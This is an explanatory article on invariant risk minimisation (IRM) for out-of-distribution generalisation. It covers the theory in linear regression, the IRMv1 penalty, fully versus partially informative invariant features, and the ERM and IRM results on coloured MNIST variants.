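# Invariant risk minimisation in classification: when it generalises out of distribution, and why it fails when invariant features carry all the label information

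## What are invariance-based methods trying to achieve?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on data from new ones. The idea comes from causal inference. Some relations between an input and its label hold in every source, while others weaken or reverse between sources, and a predictor meant for new sources should use only the stable ones. This provably works in linear regression. In classification, IRM often does no better than ordinary training, for reasons that depend on details of the set-up.

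*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pastures, and most photographs of camels show deserts. A neural network trained on such pictures can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it will then fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reported a similar failure in a commercial image recogniser. It labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside. The paper's main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from the same locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine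 other locations in the region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these figures to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at the other locations was still more than double. Beery and colleagues did not train a cow-versus-camel classifier, though later work sometimes cites them for one.

### Environments and the worst case

An environment is one data-generating condition, such as a camera site or a hospital, with its own joint distribution $P^e$ of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The training data come from a set of environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, and the predictor has to work in a larger set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ that contains them. In the thought experiment, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in a second country's. Suppose the same proportions hold for camels and sand. A rule that predicts the label from the background is then wrong on 20% of the first country's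 pictures and 10% of the second's. In a third country, where 90% of cows stand on sand and 90% of camels on grass, it is wrong on 90%. The only sign in the training data that the rule could fail this way is the difference between its 20% and 10% error rates.

Engineers usually pool and shuffle their data, which removes information about which patterns were stable across sources. The MNIST set of handwritten digits, for example, shuffles together samples from different writers, so it no longer shows which patterns were stable across writers. Adding more pooled data would not recover that information. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) illustrates this with a language model. Repeating "The capital of France is Berlin" in the training text raises the probability of that output, but that probability is relative to one distribution, so it doesn't show whether a pattern is invariant across several.

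Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Formally, a map $\Phi^*$ extracts them if $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e)]$ is the same function for all $e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}$ and the features have some predictive value. Spurious features also predict the label in at least some environments, but their relation to it changes between environments. The standard example is classifying images of animals, where the animal's shape is invariant and the background is spurious.

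The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, $R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)]$. Three choices of the loss $\ell$ matter in this literature:

- Squared loss, $(f(x) - y)^2$, is the usual choice for regression.
- 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted class differs from the label and 0 otherwise, so that the risk is simply the error rate.
- Logistic loss applies to a classifier that outputs a real-valued score $s$ and predicts class 1 when $s \geq 0$. It equals $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ if the label is 1 and $\log(1 + e^{s})$ if the label is 0.

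Users care about the error rate, but 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training. Logistic loss has a slope everywhere, and it keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) prove their classification theorems for 0-1 loss but train their classifiers on cross-entropy, whose two-class form is logistic loss. Their theorems and experiments therefore concern slightly different objectives.

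With these definitions the goal of out-of-distribution generalisation is

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f).$$

The goal is to choose the predictor whose risk in its worst permitted environment is as low as possible. Minimising the maximum risk rather than the average prevents good performance in common environments from offsetting very poor performance in a rare one.

The problem has no useful solution yet, because nothing restricts $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Suppose it contains every joint distribution of inputs and labels. Then for any classifier $f$ with outputs 0 and 1, some environment gives each input $x$ the label $1 - f(x)$, and $f$ is wrong on every example there. Every classifier therefore has a worst-case error of 100%, so the objective cannot rank a carefully trained classifier above one that always predicts 1. Any guarantee has to assume something about what can change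 between environments and what cannot.

### Structural equation models

The assumption is expressed as a structural equation model, which writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and each permitted intervention produces one environment. Arjovsky and colleagues permit an intervention if it creates no causal loops, leaves the label's expected value given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the label's remaining variance within a finite range.

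This restriction removes the environment with inverted labels, because the rule that produces the label has changed. It keeps the environment in which every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, because only the background has changed. The background rule is still wrong on every picture in that environment, but a rule based on shape keeps its accuracy. The original problem therefore remains, but it is now solvable in principle.

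The theorems on IRM use a particular model with two groups of latent (unobserved) variables, the invariant features $Z_{inv}$ and the spurious features $Z_{spu}$. In its regression form it reads

$$Y^e \leftarrow w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e \leftarrow S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu}).$$

The weights $w^*_{inv}$ are the same in all environments, while the distributions of both groups of features may change. For classification, the label is 1 when $w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}$ is at least zero, and noise may then flip it. The matrix $S$ mixes the latent features into the input that the learner receives, so no single coordinate of the input need be purely invariant or purely spurious, just as no single pixel represents shape. One therefore cannot solve the problem by deleting columns. However, because $S$ is invertible, some linear map recovers $Z_{inv}$ exactly.

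The support of a feature is the set of values it can take with positive probability (or density, for a continuous feature). If the share of cows pictured on grass falls from 90% in training to 10% in testing, the frequencies change but the support does not. The support does change if every training picture shows grass or sand and the test pictures show snow. Features have support overlap when every value possible in a test environment was possible in some training environment.

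### From causal inference to IRM

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, based a procedure for causal inference on invariance. It relies on a known property of causal models, which economists had discussed since the 1940s under the name "autonomy". A variable's conditional distribution given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on anything except the variable itself. If some direct causes are missing, or indirect causes are used in their place, the conditional distribution may change. In the paper's gene-knockout data, for example, the activity of one gene varied more in samples with interventions than in samples without, but the difference was no longer significant after conditioning on the activity of a second gene.

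Their procedure infers causes from invariance. For every subset of the candidate variables, it tests whether the label depends on that subset in the same way in all environments. It discards the subsets that fail and reports only the variables that belong to every remaining subset. If the tests are valid at level $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ every reported variable is a direct cause. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the procedure correctly reports no variables, because there is no variation between environments to test against.

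Two obstacles make the procedure unsuitable for photographs. The number of subsets doubles with each variable, so thirty variables give more than a billion. The more fundamental obstacle is that the procedure needs variables that could sensibly be causes, and individual pixels could not. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed to learn the variables. They split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction (they use the word "classifier" for regression too). The representation elicits an invariant predictor if the same $w$ is optimal on top of it in every environment. For squared loss and cross-entropy, this means that the expected label given the features, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$, must agree across environments for every feature value $h$ that lies in all their supports, but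 the condition places no constraint where the supports do not overlap.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the pooled data. If there are $n$ training environments, numbered from 1 to $n$, and each supplies an equal share of the data, that is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \frac{R^1(w \circ \Phi) + \dots + R^n(w \circ \Phi)}{n}.$$

IRM minimises the same quantity under a constraint:

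$$\text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\tilde{w}} R^e(\tilde{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

The constraint requires that no environment could do better with its own classifier on top of $\Phi$ than with the shared one. If the representation contains the background, the best classifier in the 90% country gives it more weight than the best classifier in the 80% country does. No single classifier is then best in both, so the constraint is meant to rule the representation out. This depends on the spurious correlation differing between training environments, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies the same objective to text classification, describes as crucial. If both countries had shown 90% of their cows on grass, the background would have appeared invariant.

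Although the goal is a low worst-case risk, minimising the largest training risk directly does not separate stable relations from unstable ones. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Such robust training therefore only changes how much each environment counts.

### The practical version, IRMv1

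The IRM constraint is expensive, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem in every environment for each candidate $\Phi$. What people actually run is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0} \, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and its output is the prediction or score. The first term is its risk, as in ERM. In the second term, $w$ is a dummy classifier, a single number that multiplies the output and is fixed at 1.0. The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ would change if the output were scaled slightly up or down. For a convex loss, it is zero when 1.0 is already the best multiplier in that environment. The weight $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance, and at $\lambda = 0$ the objective is ERM.

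The penalty uses the gradient because a more direct measure, the distance between $w$ and each environment's own optimal classifier, is discontinuous at the very representation one wants. As the representation gives less weight to a spurious variable, the optimal classifier compensates with a larger coefficient, but when the weight reaches zero, the coefficient drops out. The gradient penalty is smooth there. The classifier is frozen because one can shrink $\Phi$ and enlarge $w$ by the same factor without changing any predictions. If $w$ were free, training could drive the penalty towards zero by this rescaling alone.

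A small regression example from the same paper shows the penalty at work. Let $X_1$ be a cause of the label and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{noise}.$$

The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and the noise in $X_2$ always has variance 1. With squared loss, the gradient in the penalty is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$. For the predictor $\Phi = X_1$, it is zero in both environments because the noise in $Y$ is independent of $X_1$. For a predictor $\Phi = cX_2$ with non-zero $c$, it is zero only at $c = 20/21$ in the first environment and $c = 40/41$ in the second, so no non-zero $c$ makes it zero in both. At $c = 20/21$, the second environment still contributes a squared gradient of about 3.3, which adds a lot to the objective when $\lambda$ is large. ERM has no such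 penalty, and if it can use both variables, it puts a weight of between 0.91 and 0.95 on $X_2$ however the two environments are weighted, because $X_2$ carries information about the noise in $Y$ that $X_1$ lacks.

The two optimal coefficients, 0.952 and 0.976, are close, so they provide only weak evidence against $X_2$. The constant predictor $\Phi = 0$ also has a penalty of zero, and only the risk term excludes it. A zero penalty is therefore weaker evidence than the full constraint would give.

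### Method or principle?

Arjovsky and colleagues had doubts about how much invariance adds in ordinary classification. Their paper closes with a dialogue between two students. One says that when people label pictures by looking at them, the relation between picture and label is often already stable across environments, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The other later argues that if some available predictor makes no errors in any environment, seeking zero training error also makes sense from an invariance perspective, though it would take data from a great many environments.

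In the cow and camel example, the invariant features already carry all the information about the label that the input contains, yet the background still misleads the network. Ahuja and colleagues studied why IRM fails in such cases. They asked whether the methods had failed to capture the invariance or whether the invariance principle was itself insufficient. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues gave some evidence for the first explanation in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), showing that IRM in its practical linear form can miss "natural" invariances even on very simple problems and can generalise worse than ERM. If this were the only cause, a better approximation to the IRM constraint would fix the problem. But if the principle is insufficient, even an exact solution of the IRM problem may rely on the background, and a criterion besides invariance is needed to choose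 among the predictors that satisfy the constraint.

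## Why does invariant risk minimisation provably work in linear regression?

In linear regression, the invariance principle is sufficient for out-of-distribution generalisation. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, given enough training environments that differ in the right way, a non-trivial linear predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint in training also satisfies it in every permitted environment. The proof depends on squared loss, linearity, and more training environments than most real datasets have.

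The regression model is the one from the previous section, $Y^e = w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv} + \epsilon^e$, and the input is a linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features. The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero, is independent of the invariant features, and has a variance of at most $\sigma^2_{sup}$ in every environment. The spurious features may depend on the invariant features and the noise in any way, and this dependence may change between environments.

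### An example with two environments

Ahuja and colleagues use the cause-and-effect example from the previous section with smaller numbers:

$$Y = X_{inv} + \epsilon, \qquad X_{spu} = Y + \zeta.$$

All variables have mean zero, and $\zeta$ always has variance 1. $X_{inv}$ and the label noise $\epsilon$ each have variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The learner receives both features unmixed and can regress the label on either or both. The errors in this table are mean squared errors.

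| Features used | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_{inv}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| $X_{spu}$ | 2/3 | 4/5 | 2/3 and 4/5 |
| $X_{inv}$ and $X_{spu}$ | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) | 1/2 and 2/3 |

The last row follows from $X_{spu} - X_{inv} = \epsilon + \zeta$, which gives a learner with both features a noisy measurement of the label noise $\epsilon$. The best linear estimate of $\epsilon$ multiplies this measurement by $\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon)/(\mathrm{Var}(\epsilon) + 1)$, which is 1/2 in the first environment and 2/3 in the second. Adding the estimate to $X_{inv}$ gives the weights in the table. The weights differ between the environments because the measurement becomes more reliable as the label noise grows relative to $\zeta$.

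Only the regression on $X_{inv}$ has the same weight in both environments, but it also has the largest error in both. ERM on equal shares of the two environments gives the weights (0.4, 0.6), with an average error of 0.6, compared with 1.5 for $X_{inv}$ alone. IRM can therefore find the invariant predictor only if its constraint rules out the other two regressions, which have lower training error.

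It does so here. Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights on $X_{inv}$ and $X_{spu}$, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that differs between environments. The IRMv1 penalty for an environment is zero when

$$\sigma^2(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2) + b^2 = \sigma^2(a + 2b).$$

This is the equation of an ellipse. The first environment's ellipse passes through the origin and the three solutions in its column of the table, (1, 0), (0, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2). The second environment's ellipse passes through the origin, (1, 0), (0, 4/5) and (1/3, 2/3). The two curves meet only at (0, 0) and (1, 0). The zero predictor has an average error of 3, twice that of $X_{inv}$, so IRM chooses $X_{inv}$.

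The benefit appears when an intervention changes the spurious feature. Suppose a new environment sets $X_{spu}$ to a constant $c$, which is permitted because the equation for the label stays the same. The error of the predictor with weights $(a, b)$ is then

$$(1-a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_{inv}) + \mathrm{Var}(\epsilon) + b^2c^2.$$

For any non-zero $b$, the error grows as $c^2$. With both variances equal to 1, the ERM weights give an error of about 37 at $c = 10$ and about 360,000 at $c = 1000$, while predicting from $X_{inv}$ alone gives an error of 1 in both cases. Since $c$ and the variance of $X_{inv}$ are unbounded, every linear predictor except (1, 0) has an infinite worst-case error.

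This advantage is in worst-case error. If new environments keep the equation $X_{spu} = Y + \zeta$ and change only $\sigma^2$, the ERM predictor's error is $0.16\sigma^2 + 0.36$, which is lower than the invariant predictor's error of $\sigma^2$ whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 0.43. Someone who knew that the spurious relation would stay the same would usually do better with ERM.

### The theorem and its conditions

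The general theorem covers inputs with $d$ dimensions and a linear representation, which is a matrix $\Phi$ of rank $r$. The rank is the number of independent features that the representation keeps. The theorem has three conditions beyond the regression model itself:

- The rank is greater than zero. A representation of rank zero maps every input to the same point, and the zero predictor built on it satisfies the constraint trivially.
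- There are more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments. This number is largest at $r = 1$, where it equals $2d - 1$, so more than $2d$ environments are enough for any rank.
- The training environments lie in linear general position. In words, for any wrong set of weights, the correlations between the inputs and the prediction error differ so much across environments that no representation of rank $r$ can hide them all.

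Under these conditions, a representation that elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments elicits the same predictor across every permitted environment. That predictor is $w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}$, so its only error is the label noise, and its risk never exceeds $\sigma^2_{sup}$.

The proof is short. Let $v$ be the weights that the whole predictor places on the input, and let $v^*$ be the correct weights, those that reproduce $w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}$. A linear classifier minimises squared loss only if its prediction error is uncorrelated with every feature it can use. The IRM constraint therefore amounts to $\Phi q^e = 0$ in each training environment, where

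$$q^e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e].$$

The vector $q^e$ contains the average product of each input coordinate with the prediction error. A matrix of rank $r$ can send vectors to zero only if they lie in a space of $d - r$ dimensions. Linear general position means that, for any $v$ other than $v^*$, the vectors $q^e$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions across environments. The matrix cannot then send them all to zero, so $v$ must equal $v^*$.

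The proof also shows why having many environments is not enough. If an engineer splits one large dataset at random into a hundred parts, the parts all have the same $q^e$ and count as one environment. Splitting by a recorded variable can produce real differences, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that an arbitrary choice of variable may introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the engineer is looking for.

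Linear general position is a mild condition in the sense that, for any fixed correlations between input and noise, the sets of second-moment matrices $\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]$ that violate it have measure zero. Matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost never violate it. But real environments need not vary so freely, and the two-variance example violates the condition. For the zero predictor, $q^e$ equals $-\sigma^2(1, 2)$, which has the same direction for every $\sigma^2$. The feature $X_{spu} - 2X_{inv}$ is therefore uncorrelated with the label in every such environment, and the best classifier on top of it is always zero. IRM still succeeds in the example because the zero predictor has a higher risk than the invariant predictor, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, even with more environments of the same kind.

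In other respects the theorem assumes less than earlier results on invariance. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proved that their procedure recovers the true causes when the data are Gaussian, follow a linear structural equation model and come from certain types of intervention. The IRM theorem requires none of these conditions, and it allows the input to be a mixture of the relevant variables.

Proving that the invariant predictor is optimal requires showing that no other predictor has a lower worst-case risk, as well as bounding its own risk. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved this for squared loss in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. They assume that the noise variance is constant and that, in at least one permitted environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond the invariant features. In that environment no predictor can have an error below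 the noise variance, and the invariant predictor has exactly this error in every environment, so it minimises the worst-case risk.

### Why test features may lie outside the training range

The theorem requires no support overlap for either the invariant or the spurious features, because squared loss determines the size of each weight as well as its sign. In the example, raising the weight on $X_{inv}$ from 1 to 1.1 adds $0.01\,\mathrm{Var}(X_{inv})$ to the error of the invariant predictor. This increase is positive whenever $X_{inv}$ varies, however narrow its range, so a learner with unlimited data can detect it. 0-1 loss does not determine the weights in this way, since many boundaries can produce the same labels on the training data. The weights determine the linear function everywhere, including where there were no training data.

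Suppose $X_{inv}$ is uniformly distributed between $-\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}$ in the first environment, which gives it variance 1, and between $-\sqrt{6}$ and $\sqrt{6}$ in the second, which gives it variance 2. The weights in the table stay the same, because they depend only on variances and covariances. No training value of $X_{inv}$ is larger than about 2.45, yet at $X_{inv} = 1000$ the invariant predictor's only error is still the label noise.

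Ahuja and colleagues extend this argument to the general case. Linear general position involves only averages of products, and features that satisfy it still do after rescaling. Linear combinations of bounded uniform variables can then reproduce the rescaled second moments. Bounded training data can therefore meet all the conditions of the theorem, while the test features may take any values. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that minimising the largest training risk protects only against interpolations between the training environments, whereas IRM also extrapolates.

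The extrapolation is reliable only if the relation between $X_{inv}$ and the label stays linear beyond 2.45, which the training data cannot show. Wrongly assuming linearity can also cause errors within the training range. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example $Y = X^2$, where $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments. The only linear rule that is invariant across these environments always predicts zero, even though $X$ is the sole cause of the label and determines it completely.

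### Why fully informative features do no harm here

Linear regression is easy when the invariant features carry all the information about the label that the input contains, which is the case that causes trouble in classification. Suppose we replace the second equation of the example by $X_{spu} = X_{inv} + \zeta$, with $\zeta$ independent of the label noise. $X_{spu}$ still correlates with the label, and the correlation is still unstable, because the weight in a regression on $X_{spu}$ alone is 1/2 in the first environment and 2/3 in the second. But once $X_{inv}$ is available, $X_{spu}$ adds only $\zeta$, which does not help predict $\epsilon$. A regression on both features therefore gives the weights (1, 0) in both environments, and so does ERM on the pooled data.

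Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, give the general formula behind this. In the notation used here, the best linear weights in environment $e$ are

$$v^e = v^* + \left(\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\right)^{-1}\mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e].$$

The second term is the bias of ordinary regression. It vanishes when the noise is uncorrelated with every input, as it is when the invariant features are fully informative. The formula requires an invertible second-moment matrix. If $\zeta$ were always zero in training, $X_{spu}$ would be a copy of $X_{inv}$, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit equally well, and it would be impossible to tell from the training data which feature to rely on.

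Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compared bounds on the number of samples that ERM and a constrained version of IRM need when the expected label given the whole input is the same in every environment. For a large set of candidate predictors, the bounds differ only by a constant that does not depend on the number of candidates. ERM is then the simpler choice, because the constraint brings no gain with infinite data and no clear gain with limited data. But when a spurious feature carries information about the noise, ERM remains biased even with infinite data.

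### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues assumes that the learner knows each training distribution exactly, as if it had infinite data from every environment. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues proved a bound for finite samples. Their bound requires a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ to keep the squared distance from the correct weights to at most $\varepsilon$, so halving the distance requires sixteen times as much data. They assume a finite set of candidate models that includes the correct one, and a stronger form of linear general position. They corrected an error in an earlier version of the proof, which did not change the main findings.

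*PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (2022) gives a different kind of finite-sample guarantee. If a representation is approximately invariant on the training data, then with high probability it is also approximately invariant over most of the possible interventions. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it doesn't cover the remaining interventions, which may include the one that matters.

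The number of environments is a more serious obstacle. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the simple form of the condition would require more than 300,000 environments, whereas Beery and colleagues trained their camera-trap network on pictures from ten locations. The requirement is an upper bound, as *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) notes before deriving a separate count for classification, and Arjovsky and colleagues call it pessimistic. In a synthetic regression experiment with ten causes of the label and ten effects, they trained on only three environments, although $2d$ was 40. They ran eight variants, some with a hidden common cause or mixed inputs, and IRMv1 recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM in all of them, in most cases by orders of magnitude.

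The reduction in prediction error can be more modest. On a linear regression benchmark with three training environments, Ahuja and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 13.36 for ERM and 11.15 for IRM. An oracle model, trained on data without the spurious correlation, reached 10.42.

Fan and colleagues call the original requirement "impractical" and replace it with a condition on the available environments. They consider unmixed inputs, where the task is to choose among observed variables. Their condition is that, for every subset that includes a variable correlated with the noise, the best linear weights differ between at least two environments. The two-variance example meets this condition, since the weights change both for $X_{spu}$ alone and for the two features together. Their estimator, which penalises correlation between the prediction error and each variable it uses, can then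 identify the correct weights from two environments.

Two environments are not always enough to identify the invariant features. In a synthetic example from *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments leave several candidate sets of invariant features plausible, and a third environment settles the choice.

The theory mostly does not cover non-linear problems. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues extended the guarantee to labels that are a polynomial function of the invariant features, but for a polynomial of degree $p$ the number of environments must grow as $d^p$. They left non-linear mixing of the features to future work. Arjovsky and colleagues had hoped to show that, as in the linear case, each sufficiently different environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but they could not formulate a suitable version of general position and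 prove that it almost always holds. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values are highly non-linear functions of shape and background.

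## What does it mean for invariant features to carry all the label information?

In the regression examples, ERM relied on the spurious feature when that feature contained the label noise, and ignored it when it added nothing to the invariant feature. Similarly, in classification, IRM has clearly beaten ERM on problems where the spurious feature adds information about the label, but not on those where the invariant features already carry all of it.

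Ahuja and colleagues define the distinction by conditional independence. Let $\Phi^*$ be the map that extracts the invariant features. These features are fully informative (FIIF, for "fully informative invariant features") if

$$Y^e \perp X^e \mid \Phi^*(X^e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}.$$

In words, once the invariant features are known, the rest of the input does not change the probability of any label. If this fails in at least one environment, the invariant features are partially informative (PIIF).

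Even when invariant features carry all the label information, labels can be partly random, as long as the rest of the input doesn't help to predict the random part. A spurious feature can also predict the label on its own. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, the background predicts the label well when the animal is hidden, but it may add nothing once the animal is visible.

In the causal graph for the fully informative case, an arrow runs from the invariant features to the label, and the invariant and spurious features both have arrows to the input. The spurious features correlate with the label only because they correlate with the invariant features, for example because farmers keep cows on grass.

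Graphs for the partially informative case contain another path between the label and the spurious features. In an anti-causal graph, the label causes the spurious features, as in $X_{spu} = Y + \zeta$. In a confounded graph, a hidden variable affects both the spurious features and the label noise. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a graph in which the label causes both the invariant and the spurious features, so each group gives separate information about the label. Invariant features therefore need not be causes of the label.

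### Why label noise does not decide the matter

It is tempting to equate fully informative features with clean labels, but what matters is where the noise goes. The classification model of Ahuja and colleagues is

$$Y^e \leftarrow I(w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}) \oplus N^e.$$

Here $I$ is 1 if its argument is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ flips the result when $N^e = 1$, which happens with the same probability $q < 1/2$ in every environment. If $N^e$ is independent of both the invariant and the spurious features, the invariant features are fully informative for any $q < 1/2$. If $N^e$ is independent only of the invariant features, the spurious features may contain information about it, and the invariant features are then only partially informative.

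Suppose $q$ is 25% and the spurious feature is a colour. If the colour matches the clean label 90% of the time, it agrees with the final label in 70% of cases. But it is independent of the flip, so a classifier given the clean label cannot use the colour to exceed 75% accuracy. If the colour instead matches the final label 90% of the time, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy by using the colour alone.

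In both cases the true labelling rule has error $q$ in every environment and solves the worst-case problem. With fully informative features, no predictor has a lower error in any environment. With partially informative features, a predictor that uses the colour can have a lower error in some environments but, as in regression, not a lower worst-case error, because the colour is independent of the noise in at least one permitted environment. A learner therefore has to give up training accuracy only in the partially informative case to find the invariant rule.

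### Coloured digits with noisy labels

Arjovsky and colleagues built the best-known test of IRM from the MNIST digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1, then flipped each label with probability 25% to get the final label. The colour, red or green, copies the final label but is flipped with probability 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The dataset is anti-causal because the colour derives from the label.

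A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach 75% accuracy in every environment. One that uses only the colour reaches 80% and 90% in the training environments but 10% at test. The probabilities below are for a digit between 5 and 9 and follow from Bayes' rule. The colour matches the digit if it usually accompanies label 1 in training.

| Probability that the final label is 1 | Training, 10% colour flips | Training, 20% colour flips | Test, 90% colour flips |
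|---|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the digit | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Colour clashes with the digit | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

In both training environments, the label associated with the colour is always the more likely one, so a classifier that follows the colour makes as few errors as possible in both. Under 0-1 loss, this classifier would satisfy the IRM constraint and have a lower training error than the shape rule. IRM can reject the colour because it trains on cross-entropy, which also depends on the confidence of each prediction, and the correct confidence for a prediction based on colour is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other.

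Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% training accuracy and 17.1% test accuracy for ERM. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, close to an ERM model trained on grey-scale images, which reached 73.5% and 73.0%. This shows that IRM can find a non-linear invariant predictor from two environments. But Ahuja and colleagues point out that IRM was tuned on data from the test environment in the original experiment, which an engineer would not normally have.

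### Coloured digits with clean labels

The original dataset is a poor model of ordinary image classification if people label images by looking at the object. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues therefore built a version with covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between environments but the probability of each label given the whole input stays the same. They kept the two classes without adding noise to the labels. They coloured each image at random, then kept it with a probability that depended on whether its colour agreed with its label. Among the images kept, colour agrees with the label in 90% of one training environment, 80% of the other and 10% of the test environment.

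The correlation between colour and label is the same as in the anti-causal dataset, but the colour is now redundant because a 7 belongs to class 1 whether it is red or green. The digit's shape is therefore fully informative. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues describe the whole coloured image as invariant, which is also correct, since the label's relation to the whole image is as stable as its relation to the shape.

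This depends on the labels being clean, because the selection uses the label. Suppose that a certain shape receives label 1 with probability $p$, and that the selection keeps a clashing colour with probability $\psi$ and a matching colour with probability $1-\psi$. Among the images of this shape whose colour clashes with label 1, the share that has label 1 is

$$\frac{p\psi}{p\psi + (1-p)(1-\psi)}.$$

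At $p = 1$ this is 1 for every value of $\psi$, so the colour adds nothing. At $p = 0.99$ it is 0.92 and 0.96 in the training environments and 0.999 in the test environment. At $p = 0.75$ it is 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96, as in the anti-causal dataset. Collecting images by their noisy labels can therefore make the shape only partially informative without altering any label or background.

Ahuja and colleagues later built a ten-class version in which each digit has its own colour. An image receives its digit's colour with probability 1.0 in the first training environment, 0.9 in the second and 0 at test, and otherwise receives a random colour. The colour depends on the digit alone, so the shape is again fully informative. At test the colours are uninformative rather than reversed.

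### ERM and IRM on both kinds of data

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues studied when IRM is worth using and how much data it needs. From their proofs, they expected neither IRM nor ERM to be clearly better under covariate shift, and IRM to be better when the spurious feature carries information about the label noise. To test this on classification, they trained small neural networks on 1,000 to 60,000 images, with ten trials for each size. Besides the covariate-shift and anti-causal datasets, they used a confounded one, in which the colour indicates, with some noise, whether the label was flipped, and a hybrid, in which 80% of the colours follow the anti-causal rule and the rest follow the confounded one. The table gives the test error in per cent, with ERM before the slash and IRM after it.

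| Dataset | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 47.3 / 42.8 | 15.8 / 14.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |
| Anti-causal | 78.0 / 77.1 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 72.0 / 32.8 |
| Confounded | 65.2 / 65.6 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 67.6 / 44.9 |
| Hybrid | 65.4 / 67.0 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 59.7 / 32.8 |

Under covariate shift, more data from the same two environments solved most of the problem for both ERM and IRM. A classifier that predicted from colour would have had a test error of 90%, so both must have learned to rely mostly on shape. On the anti-causal data, using sixty times as many images lowered ERM's error by only six percentage points, while IRM came within eight points of the 25% minimum. IRM also needed the extra images, since it had almost no advantage over ERM at 1,000.

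The confounded dataset shows why the definition uses conditional independence. If the two classes are equally common, the colour alone does not predict the label. It helps only when combined with the shape, because a 7 whose colour indicates a flip probably has label 0 in training. In the covariate-shift dataset, the colour predicts the label well on its own but adds no information once the shape is known. On the confounded dataset, IRM's error of 44.9% was much lower than ERM's but only slightly better than guessing.

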